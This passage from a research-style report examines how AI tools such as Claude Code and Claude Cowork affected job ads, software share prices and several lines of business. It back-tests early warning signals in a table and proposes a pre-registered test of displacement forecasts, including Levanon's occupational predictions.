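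In the six months after a major release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in September 2025, job ads grew by about 1% at the lowest-rated quarter of companies and fell by about 6% at the highest-rated quarter. The rating is a weak guide to any single company, since on its own it explained about 1% of the differences in job-ad growth after that release.

Shares can fall sharply on news alone. In early February 2026, software shares slumped after Anthropic released sales, finance and legal add-ons for its Claude Cowork assistant (CNN, 2026). Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell 18% in a day, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. Software shares later recovered somewhat as Anthropic formed partnerships with some of the companies, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*.

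Investors sold selectively, though. Borri and colleagues cite research by Green, Li and Papanikolaou in which the shares of companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally did worse around the Cowork launch. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studied 31 companies around another announcement that month and found that shares fell most for suppliers whose revenue AI threatened most directly, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level.

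What a change in a company's stock price signals also depends on whether investors are reacting to its possible savings from AI or to its possible lost sales. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) found that after ChatGPT's release, the stocks of companies with more exposed workforces outperformed those of companies with less exposed workforces by 0.4% a day.

### A back-test on the five trades

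The table lists the earliest dated signals for each line of business beside the first known fall in its revenue or employment. Data may still exist for entries marked "No date found", and old price lists, contracts and filings could fill some of these gaps.

| Line of business | Orders or prices fell | Free or built-in version | Share price fell | Revenue or employment fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
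| Translation companies | After November 2022 (freelance demand) | 2010 (Google Translate app) | No date found | 2023 (market revenue) |
| Illustrators | October 2022 (anime prices) | March 2025 (ChatGPT images) | Mostly unlisted | 2023–25 (US art and design jobs) |
| Editors who add furniture to photos | No date found | September 2025 (Zillow Showcase) | Mostly unlisted | No date found |
| Meeting-notes software | No date found | March 2021 (Teams) | Otter is unlisted | No fall at Otter by March 2025 |
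| Captioning by people | No date found | No date found | No date found | Year to June 2025 (AI-Media's services) |
| Medical transcription | No date found | No date found | No date found | Between 2005 and 2020 (US jobs) |
| Outsourced customer care | No date found | No date found | February 2024 (TP) | No fall at TP by September 2026 |

Orders or prices changed first in both trades where the date of that change is known, but the warning was short, perhaps a year or less. The release of a free version was not a consistent early sign. Google's translation app came out 13 years before the recorded fall in the translation market, although it held back translators' employment much sooner. Otter was still growing four years after Teams added transcripts, and ChatGPT's popular image generator came out after illustrators had begun to lose work.

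TP's shares fell the day after Klarna's announcement, and its total revenue shrank about two years later. But the decline in revenue came from content moderation, not from customer care, the business Klarna's assistant competes with. The fall in share price therefore counts as a correct warning about the company's total revenue, but it was a false alarm about customer care.

These five trades cannot validate a method, because they were chosen after people already suspected that AI had hurt them. Anyone filling in the table also knows the outcomes and can pick the signal that fits. A useless signal could also fit by luck. If each of eight useless signals had a 50% chance of looking right in each trade, there would be a 22% chance that at least one looked right in all five.

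### A test that could fail

A proper test would start with a published list of lines of business. *AI and the Economy* (2026) could supply the core of that list, since it names Rev, Grammarly, Chegg, traditional translation agencies and copywriting agencies, among others, as likely to be disrupted. But it adds that such firms "may survive and even prosper" if they adapt, which makes its prediction hard to prove wrong. A test would therefore need to specify a date and a size of loss. It would also need to include businesses that few people expect to suffer, such as medical interpreting and furniture rental for home sales, because otherwise it couldn't detect false alarms.

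The signals need thresholds, which should also be fixed in advance. One might be a 15% fall in price per unit within a year, and another a 20% fall in a category's share of freelance posts. Upwork's data entry and transcription category would have crossed the second threshold in 2026, when its share fell about 22%, but art and illustration, down about 11%, would not have.

For the comparison, each line of business would get the exposure score of the occupation whose work its customers pay for. Anyone running the test must report which version of the score they used, because results can change with the AI model that does the rating. Lund and colleagues make a related argument for measures that researchers update, version and validate.

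Two years later, the researchers would check each line's revenue and margin. They would have to count firms that closed and ask former customers how they now get the work done, to avoid mistaking a recession for displacement. A second check after five years would be worthwhile because the losses in the study by Kakhbod and colleagues grew so much over time.

The researchers could then take every pair of one line that lost business and one that did not, and count how often each signal ranked the losing line as more at risk. Random guessing would be right for 50% of pairs on average. With 60 lines, 15 of which lose business, a signal that is right for 70% of pairs has a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 86%, so it would be hard to tell from a weak one. With 200 lines, 50 of which lose business, the interval narrows to about 61% to 79%.

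Some researchers already publish testable predictions for occupations. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) predicted that the rank correlation between its score and employment change would strengthen from −0.04 in 2023–24 to below −0.15 in 2024–25. It named the federal survey to use for the test, and those figures came out in May 2026, so anyone can check the prediction. Even a correlation of −0.15 would be weak, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ranks.

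### Levanon's predictions

Levanon's forecast for claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators is a current example of such a commitment. All three occupations were still growing or roughly flat in the 2025 figures, but he expects them to start declining within two to three years because each job is largely procedural and each has a neighbouring occupation that has already stalled or declined. He also expects underwriters and human resources specialists, whose growth has stalled, to start shrinking.

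He does not say how large a fall would count. A stricter version would require industry-adjusted growth to be clearly below zero. The figures for May 2025 came out a year later, and the detailed data pool three years of observations, so a decline that starts in 2028 may not be obvious until 2030.

Even three correct predictions would be modest evidence. In the Chicago Fed comparison described earlier, 40 of 70 occupations shrank between 2019 and 2024. If each of Levanon's three occupations had the same 57% chance of shrinking, all three would shrink by luck about 19% of the time. His case would be stronger if he also named similar occupations that he expects to keep growing, and showed that the Felten and Eloundou scores would have predicted less accurately.

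Predictions about employees would need a separate forecast for businesses. Insurers might hire fewer claims adjusters because software settles simple claims. The outside firms that adjust claims for them could then lose most of their orders or, just as plausibly, get a larger share of the difficult claims. Someone could start recording those firms' price per claim now, along with the date when insurers' existing software begins to assess claims at no extra charge.
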